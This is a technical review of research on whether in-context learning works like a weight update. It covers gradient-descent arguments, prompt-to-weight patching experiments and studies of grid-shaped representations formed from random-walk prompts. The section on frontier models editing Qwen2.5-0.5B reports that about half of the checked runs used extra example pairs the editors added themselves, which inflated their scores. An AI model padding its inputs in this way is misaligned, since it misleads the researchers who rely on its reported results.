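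De Wynter counts in-context learning as learning in the mathematical sense, but points out that it does not explicitly encode an observation. The model relies on what it had already learned and on any examples present. It never builds $\Delta W$, the matrix that a defender of the theorem could say encodes the observation. The model computes $g_i$ from the prompt, and a researcher can work out such a matrix afterwards.

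### The earlier claim about gradient descent

The idea that a prompt trains the model is older than this equation. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, and separately Damai Dai and colleagues, argued that in-context learning works by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training, carried out inside the forward pass. The core of the argument is brief. Take example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a linear model $y = Mx$ that starts with $M = 0$. One gradient step on half the squared error, with step size $\eta$, gives

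$$M = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i^T, \qquad M x_q = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

An attention head computes the second expression if its keys are the $x_i$, its values are the $y_i$, its query is $x_q$, and it skips the softmax. With the examples 1→2 and 2→4 and a step size of 0.2, $M$ is $0.2 \times (2 + 8) = 2$, so a query of 3 gives 6. The head gets the same 6 by comparing the query with each example.

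The strong claim is true in this linear case because $M$ doesn't depend on the query, so one matrix can replace the examples at every later token. This doesn't hold with softmax, which rescales the matches for each query so that they sum to one.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Position: Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, questioned whether the evidence that in-context learning works by gradient descent applies to real language models. The experiments behind the claim used networks trained specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models pick up the ability while learning to predict text. The theoretical arguments used hand-built weights with properties that real models' weights don't have.

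Dherin and colleagues drop the assumption of linear attention, but they too describe their updates as gradient descent. The patch changes slightly with each context token, and for each change they define a loss, $L_i(W) = \mathrm{trace}(\Delta_i^T W)$, whose gradient is the matrix $\Delta_i$ that the change requires. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) use the same method in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. However, any sequence of matrices can be described as gradient descent this way, because one can always choose a linear function whose gradient matches the next step. Such a loss has no minimum unless the step is zero, and it doesn't measure error on any task.

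Dherin and colleagues provide better evidence in an experiment on a small trained transformer. They compared the implicit updates from a series of context examples with the updates that ordinary gradient descent makes to the MLP on the same examples. Both lowered the test error in similar ways, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. Neither similarity follows from the algebra. However, the network had been trained on regression problems of just this kind, the condition Shen, Mishra and Khashabi objected to.

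### One patch for a whole prompt

Whether one patch can replace a prompt *approximately* is a question for experiment. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, ran a model on a set of texts with and without an instruction and recorded, for each token $i$, the attention output without the instruction, $a_i$, and the shift the instruction caused, $\delta_i$. At each layer they then looked for the matrix $M$ that minimises

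$$\sum_i \lVert M a_i - W \delta_i \rVert^2$$

If this sum can reach zero, the instruction acts exactly like a change to $W$ on those tokens. Any remaining error measures how far it falls short. They also added the average of the $\delta_i$ to the layer's bias, which amounts to the standard way of making a steering vector. Then they removed the instruction and tested the patched model.

The experiment used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. For instructions to add or multiply a list of numbers, ten examples were enough for the patched model to match the prompted one, with both scoring 100 percent. On translating French words into English, the patched model scored 92.7 percent, against 97.4 percent with the instruction. On naming a country's capital, it scored only 47.6 percent, against 79.0 percent. The capitals were already in the weights, so the patch lost part of the instruction.

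Mazzawi and colleagues also tested invented dictionaries, which no model could already know. The patched model recalled dictionaries of up to four entries perfectly and 91 percent of a 32-entry dictionary, while the model with the dictionary in its prompt got everything right. The patched model's accuracy fell sharply when questions used a different template from the one used to compute the patch. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, so a better fitting method might improve the results. So far, some prompts behave very much like a fixed change to the weights, and others only partly do.

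### Models that edit weights in place of examples

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (November 2026), Skianis and Likas had four frontier models edit the weights of a smaller model so that it would do a task with no examples in its prompt. The editors were Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, and they could choose their own method. Each got a Python session containing Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, and sixteen examples of the task. It could overwrite any weight and run the small model up to fifty times, but it could not compute gradients.

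The six tasks were antonyms, capitals, past tenses, English to French, doubling a number, and adding seven. Without examples, the unedited model scored 0 to 3 percent on each task, mostly because it copied the input. With the sixteen examples in its prompt, it averaged 89.3 percent. The edited models averaged 88.5 to 93.0 percent in the runs that the editors finished, and none of the differences from prompting was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Fine-tuning (further training) on the same sixteen examples gave 86.5 to 88.2 percent.

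These figures somewhat overstate how well the editors did. If one scores the unfinished runs as the editors left them, Opus 5.5 drops from 90.4 to 80.5 percent. About half of the runs that Skianis and Likas checked also used extra example pairs that the editor had added from its own knowledge. When they ruled that out, Gemini 4 Argon fell to 85.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra to 81.0.

In 89 of 138 runs, the editors' main strategy was to insert a task vector, the average shift that the examples cause in the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The sparsest edits changed a handful of hidden units in an MLP layer. For each unit, the editor rewrote the rows that determine when it is active, so that it responded to the prompt's format. The editor also rewrote the column that the unit adds to the stream, so that it added the task vector. The median edit by Fable 5.1 changed 8,512 of the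 model's 494 million weights.

The fixed-base view relies on the fact that a prompt can't add a row or a column. Here the edit added both, using only a vector that the prompt was already supplying. For tasks this simple, much of what the examples do can be written as one small weight change. But this supports the fixed-base view about as much as its rival. Qwen2.5-0.5B must already have stored most of the capitals and past tenses, since a few thousand weights are too few to hold a list of them. The vector makes the model use this stored information, and it matters little to the argument whether the vector comes from the prompt or from an MLP unit.

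Skianis and Likas also tested a scripted edit based on the formula of Dherin and colleagues, and it averaged only 12.8 percent. The script averaged the token-specific updates over sixteen queries and applied the result at a single layer. The theorem doesn't cover that procedure, so the low average doesn't contradict it. Skianis and Likas acknowledge that a better implementation might do more.

Prompts and edits came apart when the wording changed. The editors had built their edits for questions laid out with the labels "Input" and "Output". Skianis and Likas then asked the same questions with the labels "Q" and "A":

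| How the model got the task | "Input/Output" format | "Q/A" format |
|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Edit by Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 13.4% |
| Edit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 31.1% |
| Edit by Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 16.0% |
| Edit by GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 12.8% |
| Edit by GPT-6 Astra, told of four formats | 83.8% | 84.7% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 86.5% | 56.0% |

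An editor given four question formats in advance covered all four reasonably well, but its edits scored 20.9 percent on five other formats it had not been given. Fine-tuned models scored 17 to 30 percent on those five, while prompting scored 79.9 percent. Prompting had an advantage because its examples were in the same format as each question. Even so, results like these make it odd to think of the weights as the place for deep, general knowledge and the context as the place for superficial cues.

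Edits and examples can also interfere with each other. An edited model with no examples did about as well as the unedited one with eight. Adding one example to the edited model's prompt lowered its accuracy by 5 to 18 points, and it took several more examples to recover. The editors had fitted the format detector to prompts without examples, and an example before the question changes the activations that the detector responds to. When Gemini 4 Argon wrote edits specifically for prompts with a given number of examples, the edits worked with those examples. On antonyms with two examples, the unedited model scored 68.9 percent, and the model with an edit written for two-example prompts scored 92.1 percent.

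A related test replaced the phrase "Let's think step by step" with an edit to the model. The phrase raised a slightly larger Qwen model's score on school mathematics problems from 40.8 to 59.0 percent. Edited models scored 59.1 percent without the phrase and 58.4 percent with it, as would be expected if the edit and the phrase have the same effect. In the closest case, the shifts that the edit and the phrase caused in the residual stream had a cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means the same direction.

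Equal behaviour doesn't guarantee similar shifts, however. On Llama-3.2-1B, the edits for the two arithmetic tasks scored 100 percent, well above prompting, but their shifts barely resembled those from the examples (similarities of 0.01 and 0.00). On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a rule for counting the letters in a word, derived from the spelling of every token in the vocabulary. The edited model, with 7 billion altered weights, got every answer right, against 85.7 percent with sixteen examples. A weight change can therefore supply a procedure that examples in the prompt don't fully bring out, which supports the fixed-base view.

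### What each kind of learning leaves inside the model

If context worked just like a change to the weights, prompting a model and fine-tuning it on the same examples should produce similar activations. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task designed to have as little to do with language as possible. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, representing a point on a grid. A straight line divided the grid, and the model had to label points on one side "Baz" and points on the other "Rud". Llama 3 8B was given up to 200 examples of each label, either in its prompt or as training data.

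The prompted and fine-tuned models had similar accuracy on new points, and it rose at a similar rate, but their activations differed a great deal. By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, the activations had collapsed into two clusters pointing in opposite directions, one for each label, and had lost most other information about the input. The prompted model kept varied activations for different inputs throughout. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small low-rank addition to the weights, reduced the collapse, but the activations still did not resemble those of the prompted model. Qwen3 8B showed the same contrast.

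The prompted and fine-tuned models also made different mistakes. With few examples, the prompted model tended to divide the grid along the diagonal, as if the question were which number is larger, and to give the same label to points that shared a number with an earlier example. The fine-tuned model had some of the same tendencies but favoured the diagonal less. When the examples in the prompt strictly alternated between the two labels, the prompted model continued the alternation, even for points that had appeared in the prompt with the other label. A fine-tuned model can't make that mistake, because it receives the question without a series of examples to continue.

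These results count against a literal reading of "context works like a change to the weights". Confavreux and colleagues conclude that prompting leaves the model more strongly influenced by its training, as the fixed-base view predicts. The preserved activations fit either view, since the context may have revised nothing, or it may have added a distinction without destroying the old ones. The evidence comes from one artificial task on models of moderate size.

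Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, found that learning from the prompt and learning in the weights can compete for the same activations. They trained small transformers to label images of handwritten characters, either from examples in the prompt or from memory. When a few characters dominated the training data, the activations formed a clear cluster for each character, but the prompt's labels barely affected them. When all characters were equally common, the prompt's labels changed the activations, but the clusters blurred. A network that encoded the prompt and the image separately could learn in both ways.

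The competition shows that information from the prompt and information from the weights end up in the same place, where one can crowd out the other. The revision view requires at least this, since a prompt could hardly revise a learned representation without interacting with it. But these were toy networks, and a network's training determines how well it can learn from prompts.

### Does it matter how long a change lasts?

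The most obvious difference between a weight change and a context is that the weight change usually lasts longer, but either can be brief or long-lasting. Companies that serve language models routinely store the keys and values computed from a long prompt and reuse them for later requests, and they could keep them for years. They can also load a LoRA adapter for a single request and remove it a second later. While it is loaded, the adapter changes the model as much as it would if it were kept permanently.

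In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. A model can draw only on what it learned before training ended and what is in its context. They use the comparison to show a weakness, but it also supports the revision view. Someone with this condition who is told what a florp is can follow a short conversation about florps, and may recognize one in a friend's story. They will have forgotten all of this an hour later, but it would be strange to conclude that they never understood the word.

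Duration alone therefore looks like a difference of degree. A better test of persistence is whether the change survives the loss of its source. Suppose a prompt defines "florp" and then continues with several paragraphs about a harbour. Researchers could delete the stored keys and values for the definition, keep those for the later paragraphs, and ask the model about florps. They would then compare its answers with those it gives after the same paragraphs with no definition. Because the remaining text is identical, any difference in the answers must come from the definition's effect on the activations of the later paragraphs. If the answers don't differ, the model was looking up the definition each time it needed it. That would be closer to a person reading from a note than to the person with amnesia who has understood the word.

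Weight changes and prompts also differ in scope. A weight change applies to every input, including those it should leave alone. In the study by Skianis and Likas, Gemini 4 Argon's edits reduced the small model's accuracy on the other tasks, with sixteen examples in the prompt, by an average of 13 points. A prompt can affect only later tokens in the same context, and removing it restores the original model exactly.

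Some systems are designed to fall between adapting in context and changing the weights. Behrouz and colleagues describe a transformer as combining two extremes, attention layers that adapt to every token and MLP layers that never adapt after training. They even call pre-training a form of in-context learning, with the whole training set as the context. Their design, Hope, replaces the MLP with a series of memory blocks that update at different rates. The faster blocks adapt quickly but forget sooner than the slower ones. They report promising results on learning new languages and answering questions about unfamiliar text. In-place test-time training takes a more modest approach, updating one matrix in the MLP blocks as the model runs.

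If Hope-like systems become common, defenders of the fixed-base view will have to redefine what is fixed. They could say it is the rule by which the blocks update, which still comes from training. But in Hope the model partly learns its own update rule, so claiming that everything comes from training would be much like claiming that everything a person learns comes from being born with a brain.

The distinction already blurs in several recent open models, which replace most of their softmax attention with linear attention, the kind for which the gradient-descent argument works. A linear-attention layer can store the whole conversation so far in one matrix, which it updates at every token and applies to every later query. By the definitions used for ordinary transformers, that matrix is an activation because the model computes it afresh for each context, but it does what a weight matrix does.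 Qwen3.5-0.8B, which Skianis and Likas also had GPT-6 Astra edit, has linear attention in eighteen of its twenty-four layers. In those eighteen, a prompt changes a matrix that the layer then applies to its inputs, while in the other six the model attends to the prompt's tokens directly.

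## Whether the geometry that forms in context does any work

A model that uses only softmax attention has no matrix that the prompt can rewrite, so any revision of a concept has to show up in its activations. Park and colleagues designed a task in which such a revision seems to happen. After Llama-3.1-8B reads a long, apparently meaningless series of words, its activations for those words take on the shape of a map that the prompt never mentions. On the revision view, the model has given old words new roles. But the shape may not affect what the model does, and since early 2026 several researchers have tested whether the model uses it.

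### Sixteen words on a grid

Park and colleagues arranged sixteen common words, such as "apple", "bird", "milk" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a random walk that moved at each step to a word directly above, below, left or right of the current one. The prompt was just the list of words visited, up to 1,400 of them, and the model had to predict the next word. Since the walk could go to any neighbour, they scored the model by the total probability it gave to all the neighbours.

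They averaged each word's activations after layer 26 of the model's 32 layers over the last 50 tokens, then plotted the resulting sixteen vectors along their first two principal components. As the prompt grew from 200 to 1,400 words, the points moved into a recognisable grid, somewhat squeezed at the edges. Rings, hexagonal grids and four other models gave similar results. One ring consisted of ten fruits and vegetables, with "apple" and "orange" far apart on it. The activations for these two words were still close together at layer 6, but by layer 26 they were at almost opposite ends of the plot.

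To measure the fit between activations and map, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy:

$$E(H) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the map and 0 if they aren't. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It would also be zero if all sixteen words had the same activation, so a low value is informative only if the words' activations stay distinct. When Park and colleagues rescaled the activations to rule this out, they found the same trend with more noise.

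They also proved that if activations minimise this energy while staying spread out enough, their leading principal components are the graph's spectral embedding, a standard set of coordinates for drawing a graph. On the grid, the measured components had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those coordinates.

As the prompt got longer, the energy fell, reaching its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues inferred that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to make valid predictions. They suggested that the model does something like energy minimisation internally.

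They also considered whether the model might just be copying. Their baseline was a model that answers correctly as soon as it has seen the current word once before. If there are $n$ words and the prompt contains $l$ randomly chosen ones, the chance of this is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l$$

Llama's accuracy didn't follow this curve, or a similar one for words seen twice. It rose slowly at first and then quickly.

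Neither argument is very strong. A common cause can produce two effects one after the other, so the energy could fall first without influencing accuracy. The baseline describes a copier that is fully confident after one or two sightings, but a real copying circuit could become confident gradually as it finds more matches, and its accuracy would then also lag behind the curve.

### A circuit that copies

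In March 2026 Andy Arditi argued for a copying explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a post for the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Every step of the walk goes to a neighbour, so any word that followed "apple" earlier in the prompt can validly follow it again. If the prompt contains both "apple bird" and "apple house", an induction circuit can divide the probability between "bird" and "house" without representing the grid. The prompt also contains many examples to copy, because the grid has 24 connections and a walk of 1,400 steps crosses each of them about 58 times on average.

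The circuit's early heads, called previous-token heads, record each word's predecessor, and its later heads, called induction heads, do the copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identified such heads by their attention patterns on repeated text. Arditi tested all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B the same way, using a string of 32 random tokens followed by an exact repeat.

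Arditi then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero and ran the grid task:

| Heads removed | Probability on valid neighbours |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Induction heads and previous-token heads both matter for the task, but they affect the geometry differently. Removing the top 32 induction heads cut the model's accuracy by more than half but left the grid visible in the plot. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads broke up the grid. So the grid alone isn't enough for good predictions, but the model may still use it, possibly through the induction heads.

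Without previous-token heads, accuracy levelled off as the prompt got longer. Ablating the induction heads lowered accuracy, but it still rose with prompt length, so either some weaker induction heads took over or another mechanism was contributing.

In-context learning relies on more than induction circuits. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads from models of up to 3 billion parameters that had to learn tasks from a few examples. Both induction heads and function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task from the examples to the question, contributed. The grid task needs no such summary, and copying could matter more there than elsewhere.

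### How mixing neighbours draws a map

Arditi argues that the grid in the model's activations is a side effect of previous-token heads, which would explain why it appears even if the model solves the task by copying. At each position, these heads mix in some of the previous word's representation, and the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid. Averaged over many occurrences, the activation for "apple" becomes roughly "apple" plus the mean of its neighbours.

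A ring of six words is enough to show the effect. Give each word a vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. Every pair of words is now the same distance apart, so the vectors contain no trace of the ring. Then add to each vector the mean of its two neighbours' vectors. The first, second and fourth words become

$$v_1 = (1, \tfrac12, 0, 0, 0, \tfrac12), \quad v_2 = (\tfrac12, 1, \tfrac12, 0, 0, 0), \quad v_4 = (0, 0, \tfrac12, 1, \tfrac12, 0)$$

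and the squared distances change as follows:

| Steps apart on the ring | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

Distance between the vectors now increases with distance around the ring. The Dirichlet energy has halved, but the squared distances of all fifteen pairs still add up to 30, so the drop isn't due to the vectors moving closer together overall.

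Principal component analysis makes the result look even tidier. Any way of assigning numbers to the six words is a combination of patterns that rise and fall around the ring. Mixing multiplies the patterns that rise and fall once per circuit by 1.5 and those that do so twice by 0.5, and removes the pattern that alternates from word to word. The first two components then account for 90 percent of the variance, compared with 40 percent for any two components before mixing. Plotted on these two components, the words form a regular hexagon. A second round of mixing would raise the share to about 99 percent. The ring appears even though this toy system makes no predictions and nothing in it needs a map.

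Arditi ran the same calculation for the four-by-four grid, starting from random vectors of 4,096 numbers, and one round of mixing produced a clear grid. The real activations also show signs of mixing. When "math" follows "plane", its activation tends to lie between the average activations for "plane" and "math". When it follows "egg", its activation tends to lie between the averages for "egg" and "math".

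Jack Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, found further support for mixing. Ransome repeated the grid experiment ten times and compared the planes in which the grid appeared. The planes were very similar when the same words stayed in the same places, but rearranging the words left the planes barely aligned. Ransome hadn't expected the poor alignment, but mixing explains it, because the left-to-right direction of the grid is roughly the sum of the vectors for the words on the right minus the sum for those on the left. Rearranging the words therefore changes the direction. This suggests that the model doesn't have a ready-made "grid" plane into which it sorts whatever words it gets.

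Arditi concedes that the toy model is much simpler than a transformer. The toy model adds the previous word's whole vector, while a real attention head first multiplies that vector by matrices that discard much of it. A transformer repeats such steps over many layers, with MLPs in between. The analysis also covers only one task, in which copying happens to be enough.

The most serious problem that Arditi acknowledges is timing. Previous-token heads work from the second word onwards, but the grid becomes clear only after hundreds of words. Larger samples don't explain why it is clearer for long prompts, because Park and colleagues always averaged over the last 50 tokens. If each word's representation only took in information from the word before it, the grid should be about as clear after 200 words as after 1,400. It keeps getting clearer, so something must accumulate over the prompt.

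Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a theory of what that could be. They assume that attention at each position is a mixture of four kinds: attention to earlier occurrences of the same word, to its neighbours on the map, to all the words, and to the first token. Together, these account for more than 70 percent of the attention in the real model. Under this assumption, they prove for a simplified transformer that the activations for each word approach a single vector within a layer, with an error at position $k$ that is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. They also prove that the smooth patterns on the map then grow relative to the others from layer to layer, as the once-around patterns did in the six-word ring.

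The first result gives a reason why the grid appears late, since the limit on the error at position 1,400 is just over a third of the limit at position 200. But the theory doesn't derive the attention patterns, so it can't fully explain how the model comes to attend to neighbours.

Yang and colleagues also argue that the fall in energy is a consequence of this process, not an objective of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the total energy decreased across the layers, but the energy in the smoothest patterns increased. They add that the model never reaches zero energy, even though doing so would be easy.

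In a further experiment, 1 percent of the steps in the walk jumped to a random word. With a long enough prompt, the model's predictions no longer contained any invalid steps. A model that merely copied, favouring the words that had most often followed the current one, would also ignore the false connections, because a true connection comes up dozens of times in a long walk and any particular false one hardly ever does. The result therefore doesn't show that the model understood the map and could spot the errors.

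### Moving the geometry and removing it

Park and colleagues ran a small experiment to test whether later computation depends on the grid. They took the activation for the last word in the prompt and replaced its coordinates on the first two or three principal components with the average coordinates for a different word. They left the rest of the activation unchanged. They tried every possible target word in 1,000 prompts.

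When Park and colleagues changed two components on the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the target word in 57 percent of cases. Changing three components raised this to 68 percent, compared with 17 percent with no change and 16 percent with a random vector. On the ring, changing three components raised it from 20 percent to 77 percent. Park and colleagues called the method rudimentary and concluded that the components have some causal role but don't explain everything.

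That conclusion seems right, and the effect is large for a change to two or three directions out of 4,096. What those directions represent is less clear. They could be coordinates on a map, but the leading principal components of sixteen word averages are also, by definition, the directions along which the words differ most. Changing them partly replaces one word with another, and a copying circuit would then predict the words that followed the replacement earlier in the context.

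Ransome removed the geometry instead of moving it. The planes from the ten repeats varied slightly, so Ransome combined them into a three-dimensional subspace that captured 93.3 percent of their variation, then deleted that subspace from the activations. In ten new 1,500-word prompts, this lowered the probability on valid neighbours from 89.4 to 69.5 percent. Deleting a random three-dimensional subspace left it at 89.7 percent.

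Ransome concluded that the geometry is a significant part of how the heads in Arditi's experiment solve the task, though not all of it. The results are consistent with this, but the random subspace is a weak control. On average it contains only 3/4,096 of the squared length of any vector, or less than a tenth of a percent, so removing it could hardly have reduced accuracy. The geometric subspace contains much of what distinguishes the sixteen words from each other, and a pure copying circuit would also need those differences. A better control would be to delete three other directions along which the words differ by a similar amount. If that reduced accuracy less than deleting the geometric subspace did, the grid-like arrangement itself would probably matter.

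Ransome also tested whether deleting the subspace has an effect separate from that of removing heads. Removing the top two "copy heads", which appear from the results to be Arditi's previous-token heads, lowered accuracy to about 55 percent, and deleting the subspace as well lowered it further. Ransome takes this to show that something besides those two heads helps build the geometry, and that the two heads also contribute in another way. The first point fits easily with Arditi's account, because many other previous-token heads would still mix neighbours.

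With 32 heads removed, accuracy was 28 percent, and deleting the subspace as well lowered it to 20 percent. Ransome puts chance at 18.8 percent, the average share of the sixteen words that are valid next words. But a random walk spends more time on the inner words because they have more neighbours, which raises chance to 19.8 percent. The two interventions together therefore left the model with practically no knowledge of the map.

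Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made the most elaborate attempt to show that the geometry matters, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They had Llama-3.1-8B read walks on a five-by-five grid of words and fitted a smooth curved surface through the average activations for the 25 words. They then replaced the last activation in a prompt with a series of points along a path from one word to another. When the path followed the surface, the model's predictions moved across the grid one word at a time. The researchers could also change the predicted word's row without changing its column, or the reverse. When the path was a straight line through activation space, the predictions jumped directly from the starting word to the destination.

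Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the activations constrains what the model does, even for a layout that was not in its training data. They report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation surface and distances along a matching surface that they fitted to the model's output probabilities. The correlation was 0.90 for straight-line distances between activations.

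Part of this result comes from the method. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the fitting procedure each word's position on the grid, and the surface passes through the words' average activations in that order. A path along the surface from the first word in a row to the fourth therefore goes through the averages for the second and third. When the experimenters insert the average activation for the second word, the model should behave as if it had just read that word, whether or not it has a map. Distances along two surfaces with the same grid order will also tend to agree.

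The failure of the straight line is more informative, and it fits neighbour mixing. In the six-word ring, the point halfway between words 1 and 4 is at a squared distance of 0.75 from both and 1 from every other word, so a model that went by the nearest word would switch directly from 1 to 4 along the line. The activations behave more like 16 or 25 separate labels, each slightly similar to its neighbours, than like positions on a flat map.

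### Two graphs in one prompt

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate copying from representing a graph's structure by giving Llama-3.1-8B a prompt that alternated, every 100 tokens, between walks on the four-by-four grid and walks on a ring of sixteen words. They conclude that the model uses two mechanisms in parallel, induction circuits that copy transitions and a representation of each graph's overall structure. They base this on a belief-dynamics model of how accuracy changes with the prompt, on the geometry of the activations, and on interventions.

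The geometric evidence comes from prompts that contained both graphs in equal proportion and used the same sixteen words for each. Kowalyshyn and colleagues report that the principal components contained both the grid and the ring, in orthogonal subspaces. They argue that an induction circuit would have produced a single blend of the two.

But principal components are orthogonal by construction. Kowalyshyn and colleagues list measuring the angles between the subspaces and the graphs' own smooth patterns as a next step.

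Blending can also produce two separable structures. In another small example, ten words numbered 0 to 9 are arranged in two rings. In the first, each word is next to the words one number away. In the second, it is next to the words three numbers away, giving the order 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7 and back to 0. The rings share no connections. Each word's vector again starts on its own axis, and blending adds the mean of its four neighbours' vectors, two from each ring.

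This single step multiplies the patterns that go once around either ring by 1.25, and all other differences between the words by 0.75 or 0. The four leading components then hold 74 percent of the variance. They contain two perpendicular planes, and the words form the first ring in one plane and the second ring in the other. If previous-token heads mix neighbours in the real model, interleaved walks should have much the same effect.

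Kowalyshyn and colleagues also report a version of the Dirichlet energy divided by the overall spread of the activations. They say that the geometry develops together with the model's accuracy and that lower energy means a better match to the graph. Yet the energy they report rises from 0.785 for short prompts to 0.828 for prompts of 1,400 tokens. The reported uncertainty is 0.076, so this is probably not a real change. Unrelated vectors would score about 1.07 on this scale, and one full round of neighbour mixing on the sixteen-word ring would bring the score down to 0.40. The activations therefore reflect the graph to some extent, but by this measure they don't reflect it any better after a long prompt.

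For the patching experiment, Kowalyshyn and colleagues made 200 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt from each graph, and both ended in the same word. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced its last activation with the one from the other prompt, and checked which graph's neighbours the model now favoured. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means complete transfer, the patch scored 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

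Almost any theory would predict near-complete transfer at layer 30, because only two layers remain and the activation must already contain most of the model's answer, however the model arrived at it. The same is true to a lesser degree of all interventions at late layers, including those on the grid at layer 26.

To rule out copying, Kowalyshyn and colleagues looked separately at "held-out" connections, which belong to the source prompt's graph but never occurred in the prompt that received the patch. By layer 30 the patch favoured these neighbours too. But these connections did occur in the source prompt, and in 1,400 tokens each would usually have appeared dozens of times. A copying circuit in the source run would have retrieved them and the patch would have carried the result across, so a fair test needs connections that are missing from both prompts.

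The steering experiment provides better evidence. Kowalyshyn and colleagues computed the average difference between activations from grid prompts and ring prompts, using 1,000 of each, and added this vector to the last activation in new ring prompts. They used the same vector whatever the current word was, so it couldn't simply contain the answer for that word. At five times its natural size, the vector moved the model's preference 45 percent of the way from the ring to the grid. Subtracting it had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. A random vector of the same length moved the preference by 2 percent, and a vector computed from shuffled labels moved it by about zero.

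So the activations seem to carry a general signal for which graph the model is dealing with, and later layers respond to it. But at its natural size the vector moved the preference by only 9 percent, and it had little effect on connections that the prompt hadn't shown. The signal may just select which set of remembered transitions the model favours, and the model could identify the grid this way without representing its layout.

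### The causal test on this task

The first of the four tests for the revision view was whether the new structure causes behaviour, and some of it does. When Park and colleagues changed the coordinates of the current word, the predictions changed accordingly, and when Ransome deleted the subspace, the model lost more than a fifth of its accuracy. By Lepori and colleagues' definition, the representation isn't inert on the task that produced it. Arditi's suggestion that the geometry is only a by-product goes too far if it means later layers ignore those directions.

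The original claim that the model works out the map and then uses it has much less support. A model that keeps track of the current and previous words, and copies what came next, would produce most of the same results. The mixing would create a grid in its activations, and removing the grid's directions would worsen its predictions because they help to tell the words apart. Ransome's middle position, that the geometry is part of the copying mechanism, seems the most plausible.

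This partly supports the revision view. The grid's left-to-right direction depends on where the prompt places the words, so it had no consistent role before the prompt, and later layers do respond to it. But revision also requires those layers to respond to it in its new role, as a position on a map, and there is no good evidence yet that they do.

A larger grid would allow a more direct test. A sixteen-by-sixteen grid has 480 connections, so a walk of 1,400 steps would cross each only about three times on average and miss some altogether. Researchers could compare the probabilities that the model gives to two kinds of word that have never followed the current one: its neighbours on the grid, and equally frequent words from elsewhere on the grid. A model that only copied would give both the same probability. If the model gave the neighbours a higher probability, and stopped doing so when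 the researchers removed the geometry but not when they removed other differences between the words, this would show that the geometry contributes to the model's predictions in a way that copying can't.

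## Whether structure learned from a prompt can be used for a new task

A copying circuit can continue a random walk without a map, so a harder test is to ask for something the walk never showed. For example, someone who has read a list of routes through an invented town might be asked what lies two streets east of the bakery. If none of the routes went that way, the reader has to work out the answer from the layout.

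Lepori and colleagues built their experiments around the difference between deployable representations, which play a causal role in the model's response, and inert ones, which do not. The same representation can be either, depending on the context. For example, the grid that forms during a walk could be deployable when the model continues the walk but inert when it answers a question about the layout. A flexibly deployable grid would help with both tasks.

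*Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several fields, describes a further possibility, in which later stages of a system use the information but not in the role researchers assigned to it. This would happen if later layers used the grid's directions only to tell words apart.

### When the prediction has to wait

The first experiment by Lepori and colleagues changed the original task very little. They gave four open models (three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and OLMo 2 13B) either a walk over a grid of words or a series of neighbouring pairs from a line of words. In one condition, this text was the beginning of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the text was in the user's message, and the model had to start a reply before giving the next word.

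The models reliably gave a valid word when they were continuing their own reply, but they struggled when the walk was in the user's message. By both measures used, the activations matched the map about equally well in the two conditions, with a slight advantage for the user's message, so the geometry doesn't explain the difference. Longer walks didn't help. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert when the model has to use them later.

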